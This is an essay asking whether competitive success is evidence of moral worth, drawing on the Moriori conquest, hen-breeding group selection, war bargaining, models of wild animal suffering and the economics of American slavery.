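# Does winning show worth? Competitive success when the winning strategies involve suffering or domination

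## The question and the ideas it needs

Success in competition is doubtful evidence of merit wherever hurting or subjugating others is a way to win. People often infer merit from success, assuming that a firm that survived must have served its customers or that a state that survived must have governed well. But a party that minds such harm is worse off for inflicting it, while an indifferent rival is not, and the rival may win for that reason alone. How often this happens is a factual question for historians, biologists and economists, while what to conclude from it and what a decent party should do about it are ethical questions.

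A contest on the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, shows the problem. The Moriori, who had lived there for centuries, had outlawed war and killing under Nunuku's law. In late 1835 about 900 people of two Māori tribes arrived on a British ship. According to the historical account in New Zealand's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021*, they had heard that the islands were attractive and expected little resistance. *The British*, an entry in Te Ara, the New Zealand government's encyclopedia, reports that they landed badly weakened and that Moriori nursed them back to health. When the newcomers turned hostile, a thousand Moriori men met in council. The younger men wanted to fight and argued that Moriori outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders answered that Nunuku's law was a covenant with their gods, and the council upheld the law. The invaders killed around 300 people, about a sixth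 of the population, and enslaved the rest. By the elders' records, 1,561 Moriori died between 1835 and 1863, many of them from diseases that Europeans had brought. In 1862 only 101 were left.

In 1870 a land court added to the victory by awarding more than 97% of the land to the Māori claimants, giving particular weight to conquest followed by occupation. By then almost all of the claimants' people had returned to the mainland. Moriori custom did not recognise conquest as a source of title, so the court decided the case by a rule that only the invaders had accepted. School readers of 1916 and 1946 later taught New Zealand children that Moriori were an inferior race.

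Nobody can know how a war would have gone in 1835, but the side that got the islands was willing to use a method that the other had ruled out. Is that outcome evidence of which side was better? Most people will say no in this case. It is harder to say how typical the case is, and whether people who object to such methods should use them anyway when they would otherwise lose.

### Competition, influence and harm

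Competition is a process in which agents, groups or designs vie for something scarce and in which winning tends to increase later influence. In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith declined to define the word strictly but listed its usual ingredients: a search over strategies, by planning or blind variation, and then selection among them under scarcity. He excluded contests of pure luck, such as the card game War, in which nobody can be a stronger player than anybody else. Influence is the ability to affect what happens later, through resources, force, numbers or persuasion. The Chatham Islands winners gained it first by force and then as legal title.

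A ruthless strategy gains influence partly through exploitation, suffering or domination. To exploit people is to take unfair advantage of their vulnerability for one's own benefit. A chess player who attacks a weak defence does not exploit the opponent, because the attack is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) also distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves victims worse off than they were and than they were entitled to be, from exploitation that benefits both sides on unfair terms. An employer who pays desperate workers very little may be exploiting them in the second way. Some ruthless strategies are therefore much worse than others, since a strategy can be ruthless and still leave its victims better off than they would have been without the winner.

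Domination means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is used. On this view, a slave whose owner is too lazy or too kind to give orders is still dominated, because the owner could start at any time. Philosophers dispute the limits of the idea (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Domination*, 2018). If every group that might gang up on someone counts as dominating them, then everyone is always dominated, and the term no longer identifies a particular wrong. Philosophers also disagree about whether only agents can dominate, or whether laws, norms and markets can too. On one reading of Marx, market forces dominate producers, because those who make what they think best instead of what is most profitable are displaced by those who pursue profit. If so, competition can itself be a form of domination, even when every competitor is decent.

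Direct disvalue is the badness that an agent assigns to a harm in itself, apart from the harm's effect on the agent's chances of winning. A general who spares prisoners because massacres make the enemy fight harder is trying to improve his chances. If he would spare them even when doing so lowered his chances, he assigns their deaths direct disvalue, and the largest reduction he would accept measures how much. The Moriori elders don't quite fit either description, because they were keeping a rule that they would not have broken however much it lowered their chances.

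### Three readings of the tracking claim

The tracking claim holds that competitive success is good evidence of morally good outcomes, or reliably leads to them. People who assert it can mean different things, and evidence can refute one version without weakening another.

On the boldest version, success and goodness are the same thing. No historical record could refute this, since any winner counts as good by definition. We have to assess it through argument and our judgments about particular cases. Someone who says that the worse side won on the Chatham Islands may be mistaken, but they are not contradicting themselves, as they would be if they called a bachelor married. That is strong evidence that might and right are at least separate concepts. Carlsmith also starts from this view, though he allows that further analysis might bring the two back together. The identity version is also awkward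 to use, because if "good" just means "successful", then hearing that the winner was good adds nothing to hearing that it won.

A more modest version is that success and goodness have gone together so far. Testing it requires a sample of contests that includes the losers, and a measure of goodness that doesn't depend on who won. Both are hard to get, because winners leave more records and run the schools (the New Zealand readers are an example). There are also fewer independent trials than there seem to be. Carlsmith discusses the common argument that liberal economies and non-dictatorships have done very well for about a century, and calls that record "a little underpowered" as a study of all possible political strategies. The period had only a few leading powers, and they copied and traded with each other, so their results were not independent.

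The third version is a forecast that success and goodness would still go together under much stronger selection than people have seen. Past correlation gives only limited support for this. Suppose that among states of ordinary competence, a well-run treasury pays for both a good army and good hospitals. Powerful states will then tend to be decent ones too. But once every surviving state runs its treasury about as well as anyone can, a state can spend more on its army only by spending less on other things, such as hospitals. Further selection for power then favors states that spend less on hospitals. Anyone who extrapolated from the earlier correlation would be wrong, even though the correlation was real.

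Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives two reasons to think that recent history understates competitive pressure. First, average wealth is now far above subsistence, so people can keep practices that don't help them compete. They would have less room to do so if growth stopped while population kept rising. Second, technology has changed so fast that the conditions favouring any one set of institutions have disappeared before it could displace the others. If technology levels off, selection will have more time to act. Both points are conditional, and Assadi treats the question as open.

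A mechanism would support the forecast. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an August 2025 Forethought essay, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a ship whose crew care only about their pay but still reach the right island if they are paid only for doing their jobs. Without some link of this kind, they argue, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for a society to reach a very good outcome that nobody was aiming at. Such links may exist. Knowledge, for example, is useful for nearly any goal and may also be good in itself. But someone who wants books only because reading is useful will own fewer than someone who loves them, and the problem is worse if some useful things are bad in themselves. The essay is about reaching a nearly ideal future, so its argument has less force against the more modest hope that the winners of a hard contest will be tolerable. Models, experiments with artificial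 selection, and comparisons of mild and fierce competition in the same trade would be better evidence than a longer list of past winners.

### Who is competing with whom

Competition happens at several levels at once, and a strategy that wins at one level can lose at another. Individuals compete within firms, firms within states, states with other states, and species with other species.

In poultry breeding, for example, selecting the hens that lay the most eggs can lower the total, because the most productive hens in a coop tend to be the ones that peck and cannibalise their cage-mates, as Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, instead kept or rejected whole families, each housed together in one cage. Between the second and the sixth generation, yearly mortality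 fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the level of unselected hens living alone, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. The hens laid more often, but most of the increase came from their living longer, for an average of 348 days of the year, up from 169.

Aggressive hens beat placid ones within a cage, but a cage of placid hens beats a cage of aggressive ones. As the breeder, Muir could decide which contest counted, but markets and wars usually have no one in that role. Tiokhin and colleagues apply the idea to universities, using an invented example of two job candidates. The one who takes students' ideas and skimps on peer review may have the longer publication list and so get the job, which leaves the department worse off. The example doesn't show how common this is, but it has the same structure as the hen case.

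Conversely, a group can win in ways that harm its own members. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies could field more fighters and tended to win fights over territory. But early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced. Assadi argues that most people would probably not have chosen this if anyone had been able to choose. Selection between groups also does not make them gentle towards outsiders, because treating each other well may make a group's members better at conquering their neighbours.

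Even at a single level, there may be no "most competitive strategy". Carlsmith points out that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land, and that A can beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. A ruthless strategy that won once was able to beat that opponent in that setting, but it might lose to a different opponent or in a different setting.

### Agreement, and the rival who does not mind

A negative-sum contest leaves every party worse off, by its own values, than an available agreement would. War is the standard case. The essay *The puzzle of war* gives an example with a prize of 10 million gold pieces. Each side expects to spend 2 million on fighting, and the stronger has a 60% chance of winning. Fighting is therefore worth 6 − 2 = 4 million to the stronger side and 4 − 2 = 2 million to the weaker. Any division of the prize that gives each side at least that much is as good as war or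 better, and the 4 million they save by not fighting is left over to share. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions. Rational states fail to reach them mainly because each has private information that it gains by misrepresenting, or because neither can commit to keeping the deal. These obstacles are serious, but every party has a reason to want them removed. The same holds when the parties want quite different things. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that rivals with opposed values can often expect more from a compromise than from a winner-take-all fight.

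The harm can also fall on someone other than the competitors. North and South compete for a prize worth 10, and either can strengthen its army by forcing captives to fight. If both do so, or neither does, each has an even chance of winning. If only one does, it wins four times out of five. North does not care what happens to the captives. South does, and for each side that uses them it counts a loss of 2 in a mild version of the case and 4 in a severe one.

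| Who uses captives | North's expected share | South's expected share | Worth to South, harm counted at 2 | Worth to South, harm counted at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only North | 8 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Only South | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 1 | −3 |

Using captives always adds 3 to South's share, whatever North does. If South counts the harm at 2 it will therefore use them, hating it, and both armies end up full of captives. North has lost nothing by this. It expects 5, the same as under a ban, so a ban is no favour to it and South will have to pay for one. (If keeping captives also cost each side 1, North would expect only 4 and would want the ban as well. The contest would be negative-sum again.)

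When South counts the harm at 4, it refuses to use captives and expects a share of influence of 2 against North's 8. The two can still reach an agreement, because South would give up a lot to spare the captives. But North, which is indifferent to the harm, will not accept less than the 8 it already expects. An agreement can therefore free the captives, but it leaves South with no more than 2 and North with most of the influence.

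South's position can get worse if North sees that South will give up resources to prevent harm, because North then has a reason to threaten harm it would not otherwise have bothered with. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who does not and who can extort resources from him by threatening to mistreat them. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world worse than if Alice had never existed. South's position can also be worse if its rival wants the very thing South is trying to stop, since a rival that was merely indifferent would stop if offered enough in return. Carlsmith's example is a value system that prizes growth and resource use for their own sake. A rival with such values will not sign an arms treaty, because it likes building weapons.

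### Useful harm, by-products and cruelty

It also matters whether the harm helps the party that inflicts it. One test is whether the winner would keep its advantage if the victims were unhurt. A captor who rules by terror would lose it, because the captives obey out of fear. A factory farm would mostly keep it. Crowding saves money and makes the animals suffer, but a hen that felt nothing would be just as profitable. The farm's strategy is still ruthless because its profit depends on using the animals, even though their pain adds nothing to that profit.

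Moral philosophers draw a similar distinction between harm as a means and harm as a foreseen side effect. Warren Quinn's version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, depends on whether the agent deliberately involves the victims to further a purpose. The distinction concerns how much justification an act needs, but what it takes to stop the harm matters more for the outcome of contests. If the harm is a by-product, it can disappear when somebody finds a harmless method that is just as efficient, and nobody has to lose by the change. If the harm itself is useful, competitors who give it up lose some of their advantage.

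*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) classifies ways in which suffering could arise on an astronomical scale. It notes that agents who cause suffering as a by-product may be indifferent to it, or may prefer a harmless alternative "in theory" but be unwilling to make the sacrifice it requires. The victims cannot tell these attitudes apart, but the reluctant agent switches first when the alternative requires less sacrifice.

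Baumann puts harm that an agent wants for its own sake, out of sadism, hatred or revenge, in a separate class. Such cruelty usually takes effort or sacrifices labour, and brings no advantage in return. Tiokhin and colleagues call behaviour "spiteful" when it hurts both the actor and the other party, and "selfish" when the actor gains. Other things being equal, competition should make spite rarer but leave harm that benefits the actor, so the most successful harsh strategies need not come from the most malicious agents. Cruelty can still bring an advantage, though, when a reputation for it frightens rivals into giving way. Baumann's remaining class is harm with no powerful agent behind it, as when wild animals go hungry, fall ill and get eaten without anyone having decided that the harm was worth it.

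## Natural selection and suffering, from Darwin to models of animal welfare

Natural selection is a long-running contest, and winning it means leaving copies. *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik, 2013) describes its origin without mentioning minds. Some physical processes produce more processes like themselves, and altered versions sometimes copy faster. Where space or energy is short, the faster copiers crowd out the rest. Predators and parasites get their materials by taking them from other organisms.

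To predict which variant will spread, a biologist needs to know how many surviving offspring each one leaves. The animals' feelings affect the prediction only if they change that number. Suppose one animal in ten thousand carries a variant that gives it 1% more surviving offspring than its rivals but makes its joints sore for life. If the animals reproduce asexually and nothing else changes, the carriers will be a majority after about 930 generations. A variant that cured the soreness without adding offspring could spread only by chance.

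### The argument over struggle and progress

In an 1860 letter to the botanist Asa Gray, Darwin wrote that he could not believe a benevolent and omnipotent God had designed the Ichneumonidae, wasps whose larvae feed inside living caterpillars. He was arguing about design, but the wasps are also awkward for the tracking claim because they form one of the largest families of insects. Any pain the caterpillar feels is a by-product, like the pain of animals on a factory farm, and it may feel none. A review by Sandler and Palmer (2025), *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications*, reports general agreement that mammals and birds have feelings and strong evidence that bony fish do, but only disputed claims for some insects.

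Darwin nevertheless thought that happiness "decidedly prevails" in nature, though he admitted that this would be hard to prove. *The autobiography of Charles Darwin* argues that animals in constant extreme suffering would neglect to breed. Prolonged pain depresses an animal and makes it less active, while pleasure can continue indefinitely without these effects, so selection should have made pleasure the usual guide to behaviour. The argument is reasonable for adults, but it rules out only suffering bad enough to interfere with breeding, and we can infer little from it about animals that die at two days old.

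The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined "survival of the fittest" in 1864, believed that struggle improved those who went through it. In *Social Statics* (1851) he had already argued that the starvation of the idle and the pushing aside of the weak served a larger benevolence. He thought that hardship makes people exert themselves, that their children inherit the abilities they gain, and that people eventually become so well suited to society that they enjoy helping each other. But children do not inherit abilities their parents gained by exercise. Without that inheritance, struggle changes a population only through who dies and who breeds, and the direction of change depends on the causes of death. Darwin's theory didn't promise improvement either. According to the editors' notes on his May 1860 letter to J. D. Hooker, he added a passage to the third edition of the *Origin* explaining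 why simple organisms need not advance. In the letter itself he mentions insects that die by the thousand on sticky buds, "all uselessly killed".

T. H. Huxley, the anatomist who had defended Darwin in public for decades, attacked the idea of learning ethics from evolution in his 1893 Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He pointed out that which organisms are "fittest" depends on conditions. If the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest plants might be lichens. He called the struggle for existence part of the "cosmic process" and held that a society makes ethical progress by fighting that process and making as many people as possible fit to survive. Huxley accepted that human consciences evolved too, an obvious objection to his view, but answered that the impulses of thieves had also evolved, so an impulse's origin doesn't show whether anyone should follow it. I think that answer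 succeeds against Spencer.

It also allows for parts of nature that are ethically worth keeping, such as parental care, which Huxley's talk of combat tends to obscure.

Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and anarchist, thought Huxley had the facts wrong. His *Mutual Aid* (1902) collects essays he began publishing in 1890, after Huxley had compared the animal world to a gladiators' show. Kropotkin had looked for bitter competition within species in eastern Siberia and mostly found animals struggling against snow and cold, often together. He was right that cooperation is common and can benefit those that cooperate, and later work on repeated games helps to explain why. But in one of his examples, pelicans form a half-circle and drive fish towards the shore, which benefits only the pelicans. Cooperation also spreads in the same way as other traits favoured by natural selection, because the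 genes behind it leave more copies.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objected to Spencer's tendency to treat "more evolved" as if it meant "better". "Fittest" means only fittest to survive, and we can know that conduct is more evolved and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Philosophers have since replied that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do, so Moore's question does not by itself prove that goodness and evolutionary success are distinct. But the burden of proof is still on anyone who equates them. Moore also noticed that Spencer often used pleasure as his real standard. On that reading, evolution is at most a guide to what brings pleasure, and whether it is a good guide is a question of fact.

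### Why animals feel pain

The human brain makes up 2–3% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. Ng (1995), in *Towards Welfare Biology*, infers that consciousness must change what animals do in ways useful enough to justify the energy it uses. Fixed responses are enough in a simple environment. A frog snaps at small moving objects and may starve among motionless insects, but most of its prey moves. A complicated environment presents too many situations for genes to specify a response to each. Young oystercatchers have to learn how to open mussels, and slow learners often die, but the birds can use the skill on other shellfish.

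An animal that chooses needs something to guide its choices. On Ng's account, pleasure and pain do this, and they also put different needs on a common scale. Pain is therefore both a signal of damage and a motive to act on it. A reflex can pull a limb away from a flame without any pain, as happens in some people with spinal injuries, but it can't weigh the burn against something else. *Felt unpleasantness* (2021) treats it as a distinguishing feature of unpleasant states that animals can trade them off against each other, as when a hungry animal leaves a warm burrow to look for food in the cold.

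Animals that survive and breed pass on their pain systems, and how the others die has little effect on which systems spread. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a brood. In a stable population, only about two of a pair's lifetime offspring survive to replace them. If laying 100 more eggs produces one more survivor and doesn't otherwise reduce the parent's breeding, the variant that lays them will spread, regardless of how much the other 99 suffer.

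Ng illustrates the conflict with a population in which each adult has ten offspring. Three survive, with a lifetime welfare of 2 each, and seven die young, with a welfare of −1 each, so their total welfare is −1. If each adult had five offspring and two survived, the total would be +1. But the first population triples each generation, while the second doubles. If they started at equal size, the first would be about 3,300 times as large as the second after 20 generations. The welfare figures are invented, so the example shows only that selection can favour the worse outcome.

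### Ng's model and its correction

Ng also tried to work out whether suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature as a whole. He began by asking why starving hurts, when a large pleasure from eating and a small one from starving would be enough to make an animal prefer eating. His answer is that feelings use up resources, and each extra unit of feeling takes more than the last. A moderate reward for success plus a moderate penalty for failure therefore uses fewer resources than one enormous reward.

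The model takes a species in which *n* animals fail for each one that survives to breed.

1. Each success brings enjoyment *E*, and each failure brings suffering *S*.
2. The enjoyment costs *C*ᴇ in resources and the suffering costs *C*ₛ. The same curve relates cost to feeling in both cases, and it flattens as cost rises.
3. An animal's incentive to succeed is the gap between the two outcomes, *E* + *S*. Selection favours the largest gap that a fixed budget, *C*ᴇ + *nC*ₛ, can produce.
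4. Extra suffering uses up resources *n* times over, once for each failure. At the best division of the budget, a little more spending per animal must therefore yield *n* times as much extra feeling on the suffering side: *S*′ = *nE*′, where the prime marks the slope of the curve.
5. A flattening curve is steepest near its start, so *C*ₛ is smaller than *C*ᴇ, and each failure involves less suffering than each success involves enjoyment.

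Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness", since failure is milder in species where it is more common. He then argued from a diagram that the milder suffering could not offset the greater number of failures, so total suffering, *nS*, must exceed *E*. He named this result the Buddhist Premise.

The last step was a mistake. *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019) corrects it, keeping steps 1 to 5 but showing that the conclusion needs a stronger assumption. By step 4, *n* equals *S*′/*E*′, so *nS* exceeds *E* exactly when *S* × *S*′ exceeds *E* × *E*′. Each product is half the slope of the squared curve. Suffering is therefore sure to predominate if the squared curve flattens too. This assumption is stronger because a curve can flatten without its square doing so.

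Suppose a frog in a stable population lays 1,000 eggs over her life, and 900 of the offspring die before they can feel anything. Of the remaining 100, two breed and 98 die without breeding, so *n* is 49. Suppose also that feeling grows as a power of cost, and that the suffering of each failure counts as 1.

| Feeling grows as cost to the power | Extra feeling from doubling the cost | Enjoyment of one breeder | Suffering of 49 failures | Larger total |
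|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 26% | 7 | 49 | Suffering, 7 times over |
| 1/2 | 41% | 49 | 49 | Neither |
| 2/3 | 59% | 2,401 | 49 | Enjoyment, 49 times over |

All three curves satisfy Ng's original assumptions. The number of deaths is the same in every row, so the answer depends only on how quickly the curve flattens. Groff and Ng found no biological evidence that would settle this.

Groff and Ng also try a logarithmic curve, by analogy with perception. People can tell a 10 cm line from an 11 cm one but not a 100 cm line from a 101 cm one. Whether suffering or enjoyment prevails then depends on the budget per animal. For the frog, in units where feeling equals ln(*C* + 1), their equations give more suffering than enjoyment once the budget passes about 1.13. Below about 0.96, the arrangement that uses the fewest resources contains no suffering at all. The failures suffer while enjoyment still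 prevails only in the narrow band between those figures. So enjoyment prevails mostly in cases where doomed offspring feel nothing bad, which is a strong assumption about a tadpole that can feel. Groff and Ng suggest that a larger budget may mean more intense experience, which would tilt the balance towards suffering in animals with richer minds, but they warn that this interpretation may not hold.

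The correction removes a proof that many people had relied on. Groff's blog post *How much do wild animals suffer* (2019) observes that writers often support the claim that suffering predominates with several sources that all cite Ng. The correction doesn't show that enjoyment predominates, however. Both versions assume that feelings work as rewards for breeding and penalties for failing to breed. If feelings mainly serve to focus attention on threats, as Groff and Ng allow, the frequency of threats would matter more than the failure rate.

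### Deaths, durations and daily life

Ng also argued more simply that most animals die before they mate, and that it is hard to imagine such a life being good. The philosophers Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, reply that counting bad lives does not measure suffering, because the lives differ so much in length. Their example is the Atlantic cod, which can produce two million eggs. If a tenth hatch, and each hatchling has a tenth of an adult's sentience and suffers for ten seconds before dying, the total is equivalent to 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days, of adult suffering. Two survivors live for 16 years each. Even if the suffering has the maximum intensity of 100 and the survivors' lives are barely positive, at 0.1, the total enjoyment is larger than the total suffering. Browning and Veit put the ratio at more than eight, though their figures give about five.

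The example illustrates their point about counting, but its result is sensitive to the assumed numbers. If each hatchling suffered for a minute instead of ten seconds, suffering would outweigh enjoyment. Enjoyment would then outweigh suffering again if the adults' lives were worth 1 instead of 0.1.

Browning and Veit also question how bad the deaths are. Predators usually kill quickly, because live prey may escape. Fear can also suppress pain. Rats exposed to cats react less to painful stimuli, and a drug that blocks the body's opioids reverses the effect. Animals that die young may have eaten, rested and explored first. Browning and Veit expect fitness and welfare to go together most of the time, since the things that keep an animal alive tend to feel good. The tracking claim needs this sort of link. But Browning and Veit accept that selection favours fitness when the two conflict.

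Lukas Gloor's February 2026 essay *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* warns against taking too much comfort from the corrected model. The model suggests that suffering should be milder where an animal can hardly avoid it. Gloor finds this plausible for adult mayflies, which live a day or two and have little need to learn to protect their limbs. Baby sea turtles also die in huge numbers, but the survivors may live another 50 to 80 years and need to learn from injury. There is no selection pressure to delay the capacity for pain until the dangerous stage is over. Hunger can't fade with repetition either, because an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food.

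Some suffering has no function that selection could achieve with less pain. Internal parasites can cause months of pain that no behaviour will relieve, and arthritis often develops after an animal has finished breeding. Gloor sees no equally common kind of accidental happiness. An animal in chronic pain can often still reproduce, while one in constant bliss would probably stop doing what keeps it alive. This is a serious reply to Darwin, who thought selection would remove long-continued suffering. But it doesn't establish the overall balance of happiness and suffering, and Gloor recommends studying the lives of representative animals instead of relying on cost models.

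Jim Buhler, responding to the essay, doubts that observation will be the better guide. He argues that selection may favour suffering directly, because punishment often motivates behaviour more effectively than reward. But that is evidence about how animals learn, and an animal might seldom need to experience a punishment that works so well. There is little direct evidence on the balance. *Social information about others' affective states in a human‐altered world*, a recent review, finds a "dearth of research" on what wild animals feel and proposes adapting methods already used on captive ones.

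## Slavery: how well it paid and what ending it cost

Slaveholders recorded prices and crops in their accounts, which makes slavery the best-measured case of exploitation as a competitive strategy. An owner can profit from slaves while his region falls behind its neighbours, and a region that grows rich on slavery can still lose a war. Evidence that slavery brought one kind of success therefore doesn't show whether it brought the others.

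Adam Smith thought that slaveholders were wasting money. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) he argued that slaves' work seems to cost only their keep but is "in the end the dearest of any", because people who can own nothing have no reason to work harder than they must. He also knew that the slave-worked sugar plantations of the West Indies made higher profits than any other farming in Europe or America. He thought planters used slaves anyway because people enjoy domineering and sugar earned enough to cover the expense. If he was right, employers of free workers should have been able to undersell slaveholders in ordinary trades.

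### When coercion pays

In *The Causes of Slavery*, the economist Evsey Domar (1969) asked what an owner gains by forcing people to work instead of hiring them. Suppose good land is free to anyone and a family that farms it grows 100 bushels a year. A landowner must offer the family about 100 bushels to work for him, because they could otherwise farm for themselves, so he gains nothing by hiring them. Giving a class of landowners title to all the land barely helps, because they will bid against each other for workers until nearly the whole crop goes to the family. But if the law forbids the family to leave, its master doesn't have to outbid anyone, and if the family can survive on 40 bushels, he can keep the other 60.

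Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work cannot all exist together, though any two can. The American North had free land and free farmers, so it had few large landlords. In the South, where fertile land was plentiful and the crops were valuable, planters imported slaves.

Domar took the idea from the historian Vasily Kliuchevsky's account of Russia, where serfdom grew out of competition between states. Moscow was at war with Poland-Lithuania or Sweden for about 50 of the 103 years from 1492 to 1595, and it fought the Crimean Tatars constantly. Its taxes could not support the army it needed, so it gave its soldiers estates to live on. The estates were worth little without peasants, who were leaving for newly conquered land along the Volga, so the state gradually took away their right to move. Russian peasants were free before 1550 and were serfs a hundred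 years later.

Domar's model also explains how Smith could be right about free labour and wrong about what owners would do. Suppose a free worker produces 100 and earns a wage of 60, while a slave produces 70 and costs 20 to keep. The free worker leaves the employer 40 and the slave leaves him 50. The country would produce more without slavery, but the owner would lose by freeing anyone. In general he gains from free labour only if

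*P*free − *P*slave > *W*free − *W*slave,

where *P* is what a worker produces and *W* is what the worker costs. Technical progress may widen the gap in output, but it tends to raise free wages too, so it will not reliably end slavery. Domar thought that population growth would be more reliable. When land runs short and wages fall to subsistence, a free worker costs hardly more than a slave, and owning people becomes pointless. They become free, he wrote, "provided they stay poor".

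This theory has difficulty explaining the aftermath of the Black Death, which made labour scarce across western Europe after 1348 but did not revive serfdom there. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* describes the objection by historians Michael Postan, Douglass North and Robert Thomas that scarcity weakened serfdom, because peasants could move to vacant holdings. Domar admitted that his model could not explain the English case without politics. He suggested that the landowners who had lost the most workers wanted peasants to be free to move, so landowners never united behind a ban on movement. Scarce labour makes coercion more profitable, but it also gives coerced workers better places to flee to and masters more reason to poach each other's workers. Owners need a state that will enforce their claims, and the model doesn't predict when they will get one.

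### What American owners earned

In 1905 the historian Ulrich Phillips, an apologist for slavery, argued that slaves had become a losing investment in the American South by the 1840s and 1850s. He inferred this mainly from their rising price. In *The Economics of African American Slavery*, Sutch (2018) recounts how Alfred Conrad and John Meyer tested the claim in 1958 by treating a slave as capital. They estimated the yearly income from a slave's cotton, subtracted the costs of upkeep and supervision, and calculated the rate of return on the purchase price over the slave's expected life. For women they added the value of the children the owner could sell or put to work.

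An enslaved man working typical land returned 4.5% to 6.5% a year to his owner, and one working the best Mississippi soil returned more than 10%. Enslaved women returned 7% to 8%. Other American investments paid 6% to 8% or less, so slaves were about as good an investment as the alternatives. Sutch's best guess, from later work, is that the average return on slaves was between 6% and 8%.

Slave owners could take a great deal from the people they owned and still earn only a normal rate of return, because the purchase price reflected what the buyer expected to extract. If an owner can take $30 a year from someone indefinitely and other investments pay 7%, that person will sell for about $430, and the buyer will earn an ordinary 7%. The extra gain goes to whoever owned the person before the price rose, or owned the mother. Because prices adjusted in this way, slavery was also unlikely to collapse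 under market pressure. If cotton had become less profitable, the price of slaves would have fallen until buyers could earn a normal return again.

Some of slavery's cruellest practices were part of how it made money. Planters on the worn-out soils of the eastern states raised enslaved children whom planters further west would buy. Sutch calculates that an enslaved teenager in Maryland in 1850 had a 12% to 16% chance of being sold to a trader before 1860, usually away from family. Separating families helped the trade because western buyers wanted young workers, not their parents, whereas an animal's pain does not help a factory farm make money.

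### Efficiency and the cotton dispute

Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman reported in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that Southern agriculture was 35% more efficient than Northern agriculture, and that Southern farms with slaves were 28% more efficient than Southern farms without them. They measured efficiency by dividing the value of each group's crops and livestock, at uniform national prices, by a weighted average of the labour, land and capital used. They credited the advantage to good management, the quality of slaves' work and, above all, the gang system, in which teams with hoes and teams with ploughs kept each other moving at a fixed pace.

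Fogel and Engerman's index measures revenue for a given amount of input. Suppose two farms use the same land, tools and hours, and one grows $100 worth of corn while the other grows $135 worth of cotton. The second farm is 35% more efficient by this measure, even if nobody on it works harder or better. If the price of cotton fell by a quarter, the advantage would almost disappear. Fogel and Engerman used the crop of 1859, when cotton yields were exceptionally high and prices held up. When the economic historian Gavin Wright compared farms with the same mix of crops, he found no advantage for slave farms or for large plantations.

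Other choices also made slave farms look more efficient. According to Wright, Fogel and Engerman counted women's field work at too small a fraction of a man's, which understated the labour slave farms used. They also measured land by its market value, which was higher in the North partly because of nearby railways. The evidence for the gangs was thin as well. A traveller they quoted on slaves' teamwork had been describing how overseers used the whip. Sutch thinks the data cannot show which kind of farm was technically more efficient. Fogel eventually conceded that the calculations did not show superior management or work, and wrote that economic forces do not "automatically select moral solutions".

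A later dispute is about why cotton picking became faster. Using the records of 142 plantations, Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found in 2008 that the amount of cotton a slave picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. They attributed most of the rise to new cotton varieties that were easier to pick. Edward Baptist argued in *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014) that the main cause was torture. He wrote that overseers weighed each person's cotton every evening, whipped those who fell short of their quota, and raised the quota when people met it.

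Whipping could explain why slaves worked harder than free people would have agreed to. But owners already used whips in 1801, so whipping could explain a fourfold rise only if it became much more effective over sixty years. Better seed fits the trend more easily because it changed the plant that people were picking. The two accounts are partly compatible, since seed can raise the most a person can pick while force determines how close to that limit they work. How much each contributed still matters, because a free farmer could have planted the same seeds. To the extent that Olmstead and Rhode are right, the growth did not depend on the cruelty, and the South could have had much of it without slaves.

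Coercion did raise output, though. When freed people could choose, they worked fewer hours and avoided gang labor, even when offered much higher pay. Southern agriculture produced about a third less in 1880 than in 1860, and some historians attribute the fall mainly to this choice rather than to war damage.

### The South's economy and its defeat

Engerman calculated that income per person in the South, counting slaves, grew by 1.45% a year between 1840 and 1860, against 1.30% in the North. None of the South's three subregions grew by more than 1.28% a year, but the overall average rose faster because planters moved slaves from poor eastern soils to rich western ones. For 1800 to 1860, later estimates put growth at 0.9% a year in the South Atlantic states and 1.94% in New England.

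Southern factories earned two to three times the rate of return of Southern farms, yet only 6% of planters invested in them. One explanation, which Sutch favours, is that slaves took the place of other savings. A planter could save for his old age by owning slaves, whose numbers grew, so he had less reason to build a mill. Slaves made up nearly 60% of the capital in Southern agriculture. That was real wealth to a planter, but it added no tools or buildings to the region. Laws against teaching slaves to read kept a third of the South's people from acquiring skills, and most immigrants went north.

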